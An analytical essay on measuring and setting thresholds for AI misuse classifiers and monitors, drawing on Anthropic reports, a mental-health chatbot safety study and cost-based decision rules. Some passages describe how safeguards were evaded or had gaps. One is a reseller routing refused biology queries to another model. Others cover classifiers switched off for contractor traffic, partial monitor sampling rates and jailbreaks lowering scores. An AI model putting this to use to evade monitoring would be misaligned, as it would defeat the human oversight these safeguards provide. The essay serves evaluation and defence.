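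Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 records in a million come from intrusions. If the software detects all of them and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. That share falls to 58% with a more realistic detection rate of 70%. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are right, even with perfect detection.

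That last case amounts to about 100 false alarms a day, because Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events. A security officer might have time to investigate that many, but Axelsson expected an officer who found 98 of every 100 alarms to be false to soon stop looking, and cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills as a sign that people lose trust in an alarm well before that point. AI companies often act on a flag automatically, by blocking the request or passing it to a weaker model. These responses don't depend on an officer trusting the alarm, so low precision instead harms users, whose legitimate requests are blocked or answered by a weaker model.

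Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would write more log records while break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly. Traffic to AI services could likewise grow faster than misuse. If traffic in the example doubles to two billion requests and the number of harmful ones stays at 1,000, the false positive rate is still 0.05%, but precision halves to 0.095%. Precision stays the same only if misuse grows at the same rate as traffic.

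The rarity of harmful requests makes flags less reliable, but it also means that almost every request the classifier lets through is harmless. In the original example, 50 of the roughly 999.5 million unflagged requests are harmful, or one in 20 million. That rate is low mostly because so few requests are harmful to begin with. A classifier that never flagged anything would correctly classify 999,999 of every million requests, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

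### One user over a year

Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day sends 7,300 a year. If the false positive rate is 0.05% and errors are independent, that person has a 97% chance (1 − 0.9995^7,300) of at least one false flag in a year, and the expected number is 3.65. The chance passes 50% after about 1,390 requests, or ten weeks. At the 2025 ChatGPT average of 3.6 messages a day, a user would have a 48% chance of a false flag within a year.

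A user's risk of a false flag rises in proportion to the number of requests they send. A user who goes from 20 requests a day to 30, the 50% increase that OpenAI found over six months, can expect a false flag every 67 days instead of every 100. The false positive rate would have to be below about one in 730,000 for someone who sends 20 requests a day to have less than a 1% chance of a false flag in a year. That is close to the rate that would make half the flags right in the billion-request example.

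All of this assumes that every user runs the same risk, but real flags cluster on certain people. Here are three invented services with the same average false positive rate of 0.05%, where every user sends 7,300 harmless requests a year:

| Distribution of errors | Users flagged at least once | False flags per flagged user |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has a rate of 0.05% | 97% | 3.7 |
| 1% of users have a rate of 4%, the rest 0.01% | 52% | 7 |
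| 1% of users have a rate of 5%, the rest zero | 1% | 365 |

The company would see the same total number of false flags in all three cases. On the first service, nearly every user gets a few false flags a year, a minor nuisance. On the third, 99% of users never notice the classifier, but the other 1% get a false flag every day, which may make the service useless for their work.

Clustering also changes how strongly repeated flags indicate misuse. On the first service, investigating only users with 15 or more flags in a year would work very well, because only about seven innocent users in a million would collect that many by chance. On the second service, the high-risk 1% average about 290 false flags each, so the same rule would select one innocent user in 100. Among 100 million users, that is a million people instead of 700. A rule that counts flags needs to compare users with others who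 do similar work, or it will mostly select people whose work triggers false flags.

### What a second classifier adds

In a cascade, the second classifier receives a much higher proportion of harmful requests than the first. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the billion requests are harmful. If the first stage passes on 99% of these and 5.5% of harmless traffic, about what Anthropic's probe escalated, the second stage receives 990 harmful requests among 55 million. That is about one in 56,000, a base rate 18 times higher than in the full traffic.

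How much of this advantage turns into precision depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Assume that the second classifier catches 96% of the harmful requests that reach it, for a total of 950, and that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of all harmless traffic if it worked alone:

| Overlap between the two stages' false positives | Second stage's error rate on what it receives | False flags | Precision |
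|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.1% | 55,000 | 1.7% |
| Partial | 0.9% | 495,000 | 0.19% |
| Complete | 1.8% | 1,000,000 | 0.095% |

In the first row, the first stage removes 94.5% of the requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. In the last row it removes none of them, so the cascade is no more precise than the second classifier alone.

The two classifiers' false flags are likely to overlap because the harmless requests that the first one passes on are those that look most like misuse. Those requests are also the most likely to mislead the second classifier, particularly if both learned from the same rules and similar examples.

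Anthropic's first cascade fits this account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the cascade's first stage sent on about a tenth of traffic, and that its second stage was set to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations when working alone. The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, barely less than the 0.038% refused by the earlier exchange classifier, which worked alone with the same 0.1% setting. If the cascade's second stage would also have refused about 0.038% by itself, and the two stages were independent, the cascade would have refused only about 0.004%. The comparison is rough, because the second stage and the earlier classifier came from different versions of Claude Haiku, and because some of the flags were presumably correct, in which case both stages should agree. The cascade was meant to save computation, and there is no sign in these numbers that it also improved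 precision.

Shared errors on harmful requests have the opposite effect. A cascade misses any harmful request that either stage misses. If the stages miss 1% and 4% of harmful requests independently, the cascade misses about 5%. If the second stage also misses every request the first stage misses, the cascade misses only 4%. A cascade therefore works best when its classifiers wrongly flag different harmless requests but miss the same harmful ones. The evidence that Anthropic's probe and its external classifier err on different items comes from a set of jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't establish how much their false positives overlap on everyday traffic.

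The same limit applies to further stages unless they use new information, such as who the user is or what else the account has done. A third stage that removed 99% of the false flags in the billion-request example and kept 95% of the right ones would raise precision from 0.19% to 15%. Human reviewers could be that stage, but at two minutes per flag, each billion requests would take more than nine person-years of full-time work.

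### How common is misuse?

The base rates so far have been assumptions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covering seven kinds of harm whose volumes differ enormously.

Distillation is at the high end of base rates. At the peak of one campaign, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. On a service with a billion requests a day, that campaign alone would produce a base rate of 0.3%, and a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% would have a precision of 85%.

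A classifier can miss misuse even when it occurs at high volume. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to pose as real people, writing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Anthropic found that the instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play product and that the deception was not visible within any single exchange. For misuse like this, recall per request could be close to zero at any reasonable threshold.

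Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the 35 can't all be counted as misuse. Some had "notable dual-use potential", meaning that the results could serve either medicine or weapons.

These numbers also can't give a base rate, because the search covered only one group of users and counted research efforts, which vary widely in size. One customer of an account reseller took about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older Claude models over several weeks while planning work on bird flu.

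Precision depends heavily on how many requests each misuse effort involves. If a service receives a billion requests a month and ten misuse efforts consist of ten requests each, the base rate is one in ten million, and the classifier from the earlier example has a precision of 0.019%. If the same people send 3,000 requests per effort instead, the base rate is one in 33,000 and precision is 5.4%.

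The count is also incomplete, since a company can count only what it finds. In one case, a platform that resold model access to life-science researchers sent requests through a service that kept no records of their content. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned within days and changed its software to send biology questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

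Deciding which flags were right is harder. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) likewise reports that the company banned the accounts but could not determine what the researchers intended. Specialists had investigated these cases at length, with access to many messages and to account data, whereas a classifier usually has only one conversation to judge from.

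The reseller case began when the biology classifier blocked a grant application for work on the chikungunya virus. The proposal concerned changes to how the virus spreads and evades immunity, with the work to be done at a military research institute. The flag was right under the classifier's rules, but it is unknown whether the project was meant to produce a weapon or a vaccine.

The same uncertainty affects the requests that passed. The classifier let through the orthopoxvirus request because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus, although knowledge of the genes involved would also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen their function. It also let through most of the work in two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic says this was deliberate, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons and these researchers were designing new compounds.

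Account bans do not show how many flags were right either. In the two toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the users had evaded regional restrictions.

For biology, precision can therefore mean either the share of flags that fall within the written rules or the share that come from people who would do harm. Trained reviewers can estimate the first, but Anthropic's investigators could not establish the second even for the handful of cases they chose to publish. The second share must be lower wherever the rules cover legitimate research, and it is what most people mean when they ask how many flags are right.

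### Precision on a test set and in traffic

Tuzhykov avoided the problem of intent by writing the test cases to order, so that the right answer was known in advance. For the English cases, the study also recalculated precision for services where harmful messages are less common than in the test:

| Type of harm | Precision on the test set, about half harmful | If 10% of messages are harmful | If 5% are | If 1% are |
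|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 95.7% | 49.9% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Recruiting people to move stolen money | 98.2% | 61.8% | 43.4% | 12.8% |
| Romance scams | 100% | 73.3% | 56.5% | 20.0% |

The last three columns give cautious lower limits, based on the lowest recall and the highest false positive rate that are reasonably compatible with the results. For romance scams, the service made no false positives, but the test had fewer than 120 harmless English messages of that type, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2%.

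The best single estimates are less severe. Across all six types of harm in English, the service caught 88.6% of harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 41% of flags would be right. At the one-in-a-million base rate from the earlier example, about one flag in 15,000 would be right.

That last figure is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov deliberately made most of the harmless cases difficult. Many were harmful messages with only the harmful element removed, or genuine warnings from banks. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the minimally edited messages, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of the 99 everyday messages on unrelated subjects. Everyday messages make up most of what a real service receives, so its false positive rate on real traffic could be far below 1.3%. But 99 messages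 are too few to show how far below, because a service that wrongly flagged 1% of everyday messages would still have a 37% chance of flagging none of the 99.

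## How can such small error rates be measured?

A test in which a classifier makes no errors only sets an upper limit on its error rate, and larger tests set lower limits. If the false positive rate is p, the chance of no false flags among n independent harmless items is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Tuteliq Detect falsely flagged none of the 99 everyday messages in its test, so the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3%.

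Any false flags in the test raise the number of items needed:

| False flags found | 95% upper bound | Items needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Items needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12,600 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 21,000 | 10.5 million |

A classifier that meets the target can still fail such a test. With a true rate of 0.04%, it has only a 9% chance of producing no false flags on 6,000 items. Even at 0.01%, the chance is just 55%.

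Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. The margin of error depends on how many errors the test finds, and about 100 errors give a margin of 20% of the estimated rate either way. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, finding 100 errors takes about 200,000 harmless items.

These sample sizes also assume that the items are independent, but real flags cluster on certain users, so one request from each of 6,000 people is much more informative than 100 requests from each of 60.

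### The 2025 refusal measurement

*Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's original system, measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from the company's chat service, Claude.ai. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. Anthropic's announcement of the system says the rise was not statistically significant.

The rise is hard to measure because the model already refused some requests without the classifiers, and the number of those refusals varies by chance. If it refused 2% of conversations by itself (an invented figure), and the two refusal rates came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the rise would run from about −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. The result would then be consistent with no effect or with an effect more than twice the measured rise.

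Comparing the two systems conversation by conversation can give a tighter estimate. If both processed the same 5,000 conversations, and the only differences were 19 that the guarded system alone refused, the interval would be about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. But 5,000 conversations are too few to measure a rate as low as 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain 2.5 refusals on average, and 8% of such samples would contain none.

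*Constitutional Classifiers++* compared its 0.05% with this 0.38%, but the 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38 is an increase over the unguarded model, measured in conversations. The 0.38 also comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. For a version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the 2025 paper gives a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

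Outside testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a different version, a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks a usable version would miss. The two error rates describe a working classifier only if they are measured on the same version at the same threshold.

### Public conversations, live traffic and curated tests

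Developers can set a threshold before launch by running the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. For a flag rate of 0.1%, they choose the score that one conversation in 1,000 exceeds. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, only ten would exceed it, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. In the whole collection, roughly 1,000 would exceed it, and the margin of error would be about 6% of the flag rate.

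A larger sample does not make WildChat representative of another company's users. The systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated this way refused a smaller share of live traffic than of WildChat, but a service used by many chemists could easily have a higher refusal rate. WildChat may also contain some real misuse, so the 0.1% may not be purely a false positive rate.

Shadow deployment solves the problem of representativeness because it uses the company's own traffic. It also provides plenty of data, since a million queries are enough to measure a flag rate of 0.05% with a relative margin of error of about 9%. But users never see a block in a shadow deployment, so it cannot show how they would respond to one, for example by rephrasing and trying again.

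The bigger weakness is that live traffic has no true labels, since Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Small reviewing errors also distort the results when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of a billion requests, the classifier produced 950 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones. If reviewers mistook 1% of the false flags for misuse, they would add about 5,000 cases to the 950, and measured precision would be 1.2% instead of 0.19%.

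Curated test sets have known labels, but their mix of items differs from real traffic. Alongside WildChat, the 2025 team used OR-Bench, a curated set of harmless prompts that look harmful. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 5 percentage points of false positives on OR-Bench. For WildChat conversations with several turns, the limit was 0.5 points. A 5% rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty may be acceptable on a service where such prompts are rare.

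Estimating a whole service's error rate from test results requires weighting each kind of message by its share of traffic. For example, 0.1% of a service's messages might resemble the minimally edited messages in Tuzhykov's test, 1% might be legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, and the rest might be everyday messages. At the rates Tuzhykov measured, the first two groups would add about 0.006% and 0.013% to the overall false positive rate. The everyday messages could add between zero and 3%, because the test included only 99 of them. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from these everyday messages, which are also the easiest to collect.

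Even the labels in a curated set can be wrong. A language model that checked Tuzhykov's first batch classified 38 of 71 supposedly harmless messages written by Google's Gemini as still containing the harmful element. Correct flags on those messages would have counted as false positives, so Tuzhykov replaced the messages.

A curated test in which half the items are harmful also overstates precision, as Tuzhykov's recalculated figures showed, and it contains far too few harmless items to correct the estimate reliably. If one query in a million is harmful, showing that at least half of all flags would be correct requires a test with more than three million harmless items and no false flags.

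### Why misses are harder to measure

Missed misuse is harder to measure than false positives. Users can complain about a false positive, and reviewers can examine the flagged request, but someone whose misuse goes undetected has no reason to report it, and reviewers rarely see unflagged requests. Reading a random sample of unflagged requests is impractical when misuse is very rare. In the billion-request example, about one unflagged request in 20 million was harmful, so reviewers would have to read an average of 20 million to find one miss.

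The rule of three also applies to misses, but n then counts only harmful items. Showing that a miss rate is below 5% takes about 60 harmful items, all of them caught. If one request in a million is harmful, a random sample would need about 60 million requests to include that many.

Developers therefore rely on attacks by hired testers or on harmful examples written for testing, which may not resemble real misuse. In Tuzhykov's test, Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini, the two models that wrote most of the test. It caught only 19 of the 28 (68%) written by a third model, Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen sample is small, but the gap suggests that a miss rate measured on one model's writing may not hold for another's.

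### Estimating misses from 20,000 conversations

Another approach uses a second, more sensitive detector to choose which real conversations people read. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Ash has two safeguards for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot is meant to offer crisis resources, such as the number of the US crisis line, and a separate classifier looks for signs of risk.

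The researchers took random samples of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model, the judge, assessed each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not:

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed, out of four runs | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
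| Of these, detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one of those, the user promised to contact another person, but Ash gave no hotline number.

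Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. But the 800 are all the conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which clinicians found no risk. A miss rate should count only real cases, and their number is uncertain because the clinicians did not read the 456 conversations that the classifier had also detected. The two safeguards together missed 3 real cases, which is 0.6% if all 456 were real (3 of 536) and 3.8% if none were (3 of 80). The classifier alone missed 80 real cases, or at least 15% of those the judge found.

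The judge can miss cases too, so clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the automated systems had classified them. They found six that involved risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%. Six in 600 is 1%, which suggests that roughly 200 of the 20,000 conversations involve risk. By that estimate, the classifier alone missed about 40% of real cases.

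With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% for the share of all conversations in which both safeguards fail. This bound is weak because only about 1% of conversations involve risk, so a system that failed in half of those risky conversations would also have an overall failure rate of 0.5%.

For a tighter estimate, Stamatis and colleagues divide the three known failures by the judge's recall, which gives between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in cases the judge misses than in those it finds, but obscure language could cause both to miss the same cases. For example, one user referred to self-harm with a private code of shapes and colours, and the classifier did not detect the code when it appeared by itself. The September sample is somewhat reassuring, since the researchers found no failures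 among 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice in four runs. This puts the failure rate in that group below about 0.94%.

The same design would be harder to use for weapons misuse. At a base rate of one in a million, a sample of 20,000 requests would probably contain no misuse, and anyone misusing the system would try to hide it. A company could read more of the requests that score just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. But it would still learn little about misuse that scores near zero.

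### Traffic the classifier never sees

The share of all misuse that a company catches is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of misuse that reaches the classifier. If recall is 95% but a tenth of misuse arrives by a route with no classifier, the company catches 85.5% of misuse, though testing the classifier alone would still give 95%.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in a risk report. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them inadequately, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The classifiers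 did not run because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

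How reassuring this is depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed. The 378 flagged test transcripts show that it could recognise at least some. If Anthropic knows how many such transcripts existed in total, it could estimate Sonnet 5's recall from the share it flagged. That estimate could still be off, because real misusers may disguise their requests differently from testers. The review also checked only what people wrote, so it could have missed cases where the harm was clear only from the model's answer.

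Some monitoring deliberately covers only part of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor of AI agents in Anthropic's internal work checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the monitor picks items at random, an incident spread over 100 items in that other traffic has an 18% chance of having at least one item checked.

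thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere. Counting flags separately for each route into the model would reveal many of them. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic in December 2025, while the gap was still open, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Even at a hundredth of that rate there would have been 665, or about two a day, so several days without a single flag would have been a warning that the classifier or its logging was off.

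## How is the threshold chosen?

Once a company has measured its classifier's error rates at several thresholds, it can choose one by deciding how many false positives it will tolerate and accepting the resulting misses, as is usual in biometrics. Or it can estimate the harm from each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total.

### Fixing the false positive rate

An agency that runs a watchlist might decide that one search in 1,000 may wrongly return someone, which is an FPIR of 0.1%. It then finds the threshold that gives this rate and measures the miss rate at that threshold. Grother and colleagues treat the miss rate at a low FPIR as the measure that matters for identification, where the threshold is high, the system returns few candidates or none, and a person checks only the alarms. The number of staff available to check alarms may determine the highest FPIR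 the agency can accept.

In investigations, by contrast, police search without a threshold. The system always returns its best candidates for an examiner to compare, so the FPIR is 100%, but it misses fewer people. With 12 million people in the gallery, one of the best algorithms of 2018 failed to rank the right person first in 0.25% of searches, but left that person out of the top 50 in only 0.06%. Examiners benefit from the longer list only if they have time to look at 50 faces.

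A classifier that blocks requests while users wait resembles a watchlist, while a monitor that selects conversations for human review is closer to an investigation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to assess the conversation, then gives a brief verdict with a priority score for review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both missed.

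A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, but it can work for a review queue because reviewers can start with the highest priority scores and stop when they run out of time.

Setting the threshold by fixing the false positive rate is practical because it requires only ordinary traffic. Anthropic did roughly this when it set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But the method doesn't determine whether the rate should be 0.1%, 1% or 0.01%. The threshold also doesn't change if misuse becomes ten times as common or ten times as dangerous.

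### Putting a cost on each error

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold from the base rate and the costs of the two kinds of error. Let π be the base rate of harmful requests, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_M the cost of a miss. The likelihood ratio of a classifier's score, L, is how many times more common that score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request with this score is harmful are L × π / (1 − π).

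Blocking the request costs C_FP if it is harmless, and letting it through costs C_M if it is harmful. Blocking is cheaper on average when the odds of harm multiplied by C_M exceed C_FP, which means when

L > (C_FP / C_M) × (1 − π) / π.

At a base rate of one in a million, the last factor is almost exactly a million. The rule then gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | Likelihood ratio needed to block | Chance of misuse at that point |
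|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 is mild evidence that the request is harmless. So if a miss is ten million times as bad as a false positive, the company should block even requests that look somewhat safer than average, and let through only those that look clearly safe. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the company should block a request only if its score is at least 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

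A miss could plausibly cost 10,000 or 10 million times as much as a false positive, depending on the request. Suppose a false positive wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time. At the lower ratio, a miss does $10,000 of expected harm, which might describe help with an ordinary computer break-in. At the higher ratio, it does $10 million, the expected harm from a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster.

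A request's topic alone can supply much of the evidence. Suppose that biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic and that a company worries only about biological misuse. A biology topic then has a likelihood ratio of 100, which is just enough to justify a block at the lower of the two cost ratios. If the cost ratio is any higher and the classifier cannot tell one biology question from another, blocking all of biology has the lowest expected loss. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026.

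The rule applies to the request at the threshold, and not to the average flag. In the first section's invented example of a million requests, 200 of them misuse, the total costs at the three thresholds are as follows, counting each false positive as 1:

| Threshold | Misses | False flags | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 50 | Total if a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 4,810 | 4,860 | 5,310 | 9,810 |
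| Middle | 40 | 640 | 840 | 2,640 | 20,640 |
| High | 100 | 100 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |

The middle threshold is the best of the three when a miss is between 9 and 139 times as bad as a false positive. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 9 false flags per extra catch, and lowering it from middle to low catches 30 more but adds 139 false flags for each. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the low threshold is therefore worse than the middle one, even though it averages only about 25 false flags per catch.

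The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the base rate or how bad a miss is very well, particularly for weapons. A company can avoid stating either by fixing a false positive rate, but the rate it picks still implies assumptions about both. In the British police test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2% and raised the miss rate from 1.0% to 2.6%. If one search in 1,000 is for an enrolled person, then over 100,000 searches the higher threshold avoids about 2,500 false positives and adds 1.6 misses. The higher threshold is then better only if a miss is less than about 1,560 times as bad as a false positive. If half the searches are for enrolled people, it is better only if a miss is less than about 1.6 times as bad.

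### When the number of requests matters

Request volume does not appear in the rule. With V requests, the expected total cost at a threshold t is

V × [π × miss rate(t) × C_M + (1 − π) × false positive rate(t) × C_FP].

Doubling V doubles this total at every threshold, so the same threshold still minimizes it. A service with a billion requests a day should therefore use the same threshold as one with a million, provided that the mix of requests and the harm from each type of error are the same. If only the harmless traffic grows, the threshold should rise because the base rate has fallen.

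This result assumes that the harm from errors adds up, so that a hundred misses do a hundred times as much harm as one. It also assumes that the company can handle any number of flags. Volume does matter when either assumption fails.

Suppose reviewers must check every flag and can handle 800 a day. The invented service, with a million requests a day, can just manage the middle threshold, which produces 800 flags. If its traffic doubles with the same mix, the middle threshold produces 1,600. The company then has to move to the high threshold, with 400 flags, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 50%.

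A cap on total misses instead pushes the threshold down as volume grows. If the company will accept no more than 40 misses a day, the middle threshold is enough for a million requests. At two million it would miss 80, so the company must use the low threshold, which misses 20 and produces 10,000 flags.

If a service with both limits keeps growing, eventually no threshold will satisfy them, and it will need a better classifier or more reviewers. Whether a cap is reasonable depends on how much harm a miss can cause. Under the cost rule, a company that doubles its traffic accepts twice as many expected disasters, on the grounds that the benefits have doubled too. A government that will tolerate only a fixed risk of an engineered pandemic, whatever the benefits, would want the cap.

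### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's decisions about Claude Fable 5 are an unusually public record of a company making these choices. The figures below come from the company's own announcements, except the last, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports:

| 2026 | Change | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Launch with a wide safety margin and almost all biology blocked | Fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions |
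| July | New cyber classifier after a reported bypass | More flags on harmless coding work |
| August | Biology rules rewritten, classifier retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, with revised cyber rules and safeguards | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. Under the cost rule, a more capable model lowers the threshold because a miss does more harm.

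The safety margin is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It prohibits some uses, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as breaking into systems for an authorised security test, because the classifier cannot verify the authorisation. It would prefer to allow most low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and all benign use, such as debugging. Because of the margin, however, it blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual use and some benign requests.

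The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.9 and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. The request would pass a threshold of 0.7, but a threshold of 0.5 would still catch it. According to Anthropic, a minor jailbreak gets a user into the margin, where most of the newly unblocked requests are harmless.

How much harm a miss does also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's cyber rules are meant to block searches for software flaws that no other widely available model could find. If many models can find a flaw, blocking Fable does little to stop an attacker and hinders people trying to fix it. By this reasoning, a threshold that was right in June becomes too strict as other companies' models catch up.

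The figures in the table can't be combined into a current fallback rate. The June figure counts sessions with at least one fallback, the August figure covers only biology, and the September figure counts interventions per session. If a user's sessions went from five cyber interventions each to two, the September measure would fall by 60%, even though every session still had at least one. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1. This is probably the August reduction again, since Anthropic says in the system card that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

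Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the November model still has strong safeguards in both fields. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company is still calibrating its systems and expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but gives no number.

For most business customers, OpenAI applies its threshold to the customer's traffic rather than to a single request. It temporarily withdraws access to its cyber models when suspicious activity in that traffic passes a set level. Losing access harms an innocent customer much more than losing one answer, so under the cost rule, withdrawing access should require stronger evidence. Several suspicious requests can provide that evidence. Two independent requests with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100. Requests from the same legitimate security tester are not independent,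 though, so their combined ratio would be much lower.

### Three ways to reduce false flags

A company can reduce its flags by raising the threshold, improving the classifier or narrowing what it prohibits, and readers can't tell which it did from the number of flags alone. In the invented example, moving from the low threshold to the middle one cuts false flags by 87% but raises misses from 10 to 40. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about the same percentage in August. A better classifier could make the same cut with no extra misses.

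Better discrimination changes what a company should block even if it weighs misses against false positives as before. In the earlier case, biology is 1% of harmless traffic and contains all the misuse, and one miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives. Suppose a retrained classifier can identify a group of everyday questions that contains 85% of harmless biology requests but only 1% of the misuse. The likelihood ratio for that group is about 1.2 (0.01 / 0.0085), far below the 100 needed to justify a block. For the remaining biology requests it is 660 (0.99 / 0.0015). The company should release the first group and keep blocking the second, which would miss 1% of the misuse. Without the better classifier, releasing 85% of biology requests at random would release about 85% of the misuse.

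Anthropic describes the August update as mostly this kind of improvement. The new rules specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. After the retraining, the company verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that virology and toxicology remained off limits, so at least part of the old boundary stayed in place.

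Narrowing the rules can turn a correct flag into a false positive. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. Flagging a request to search source code for the kind of subtle flaw that only top experts find was correct under Fable 5's rules, but would be a false positive under Fable 5.1's. Removing these flags reduces the number of interventions without changing how well the classifier tells requests apart.

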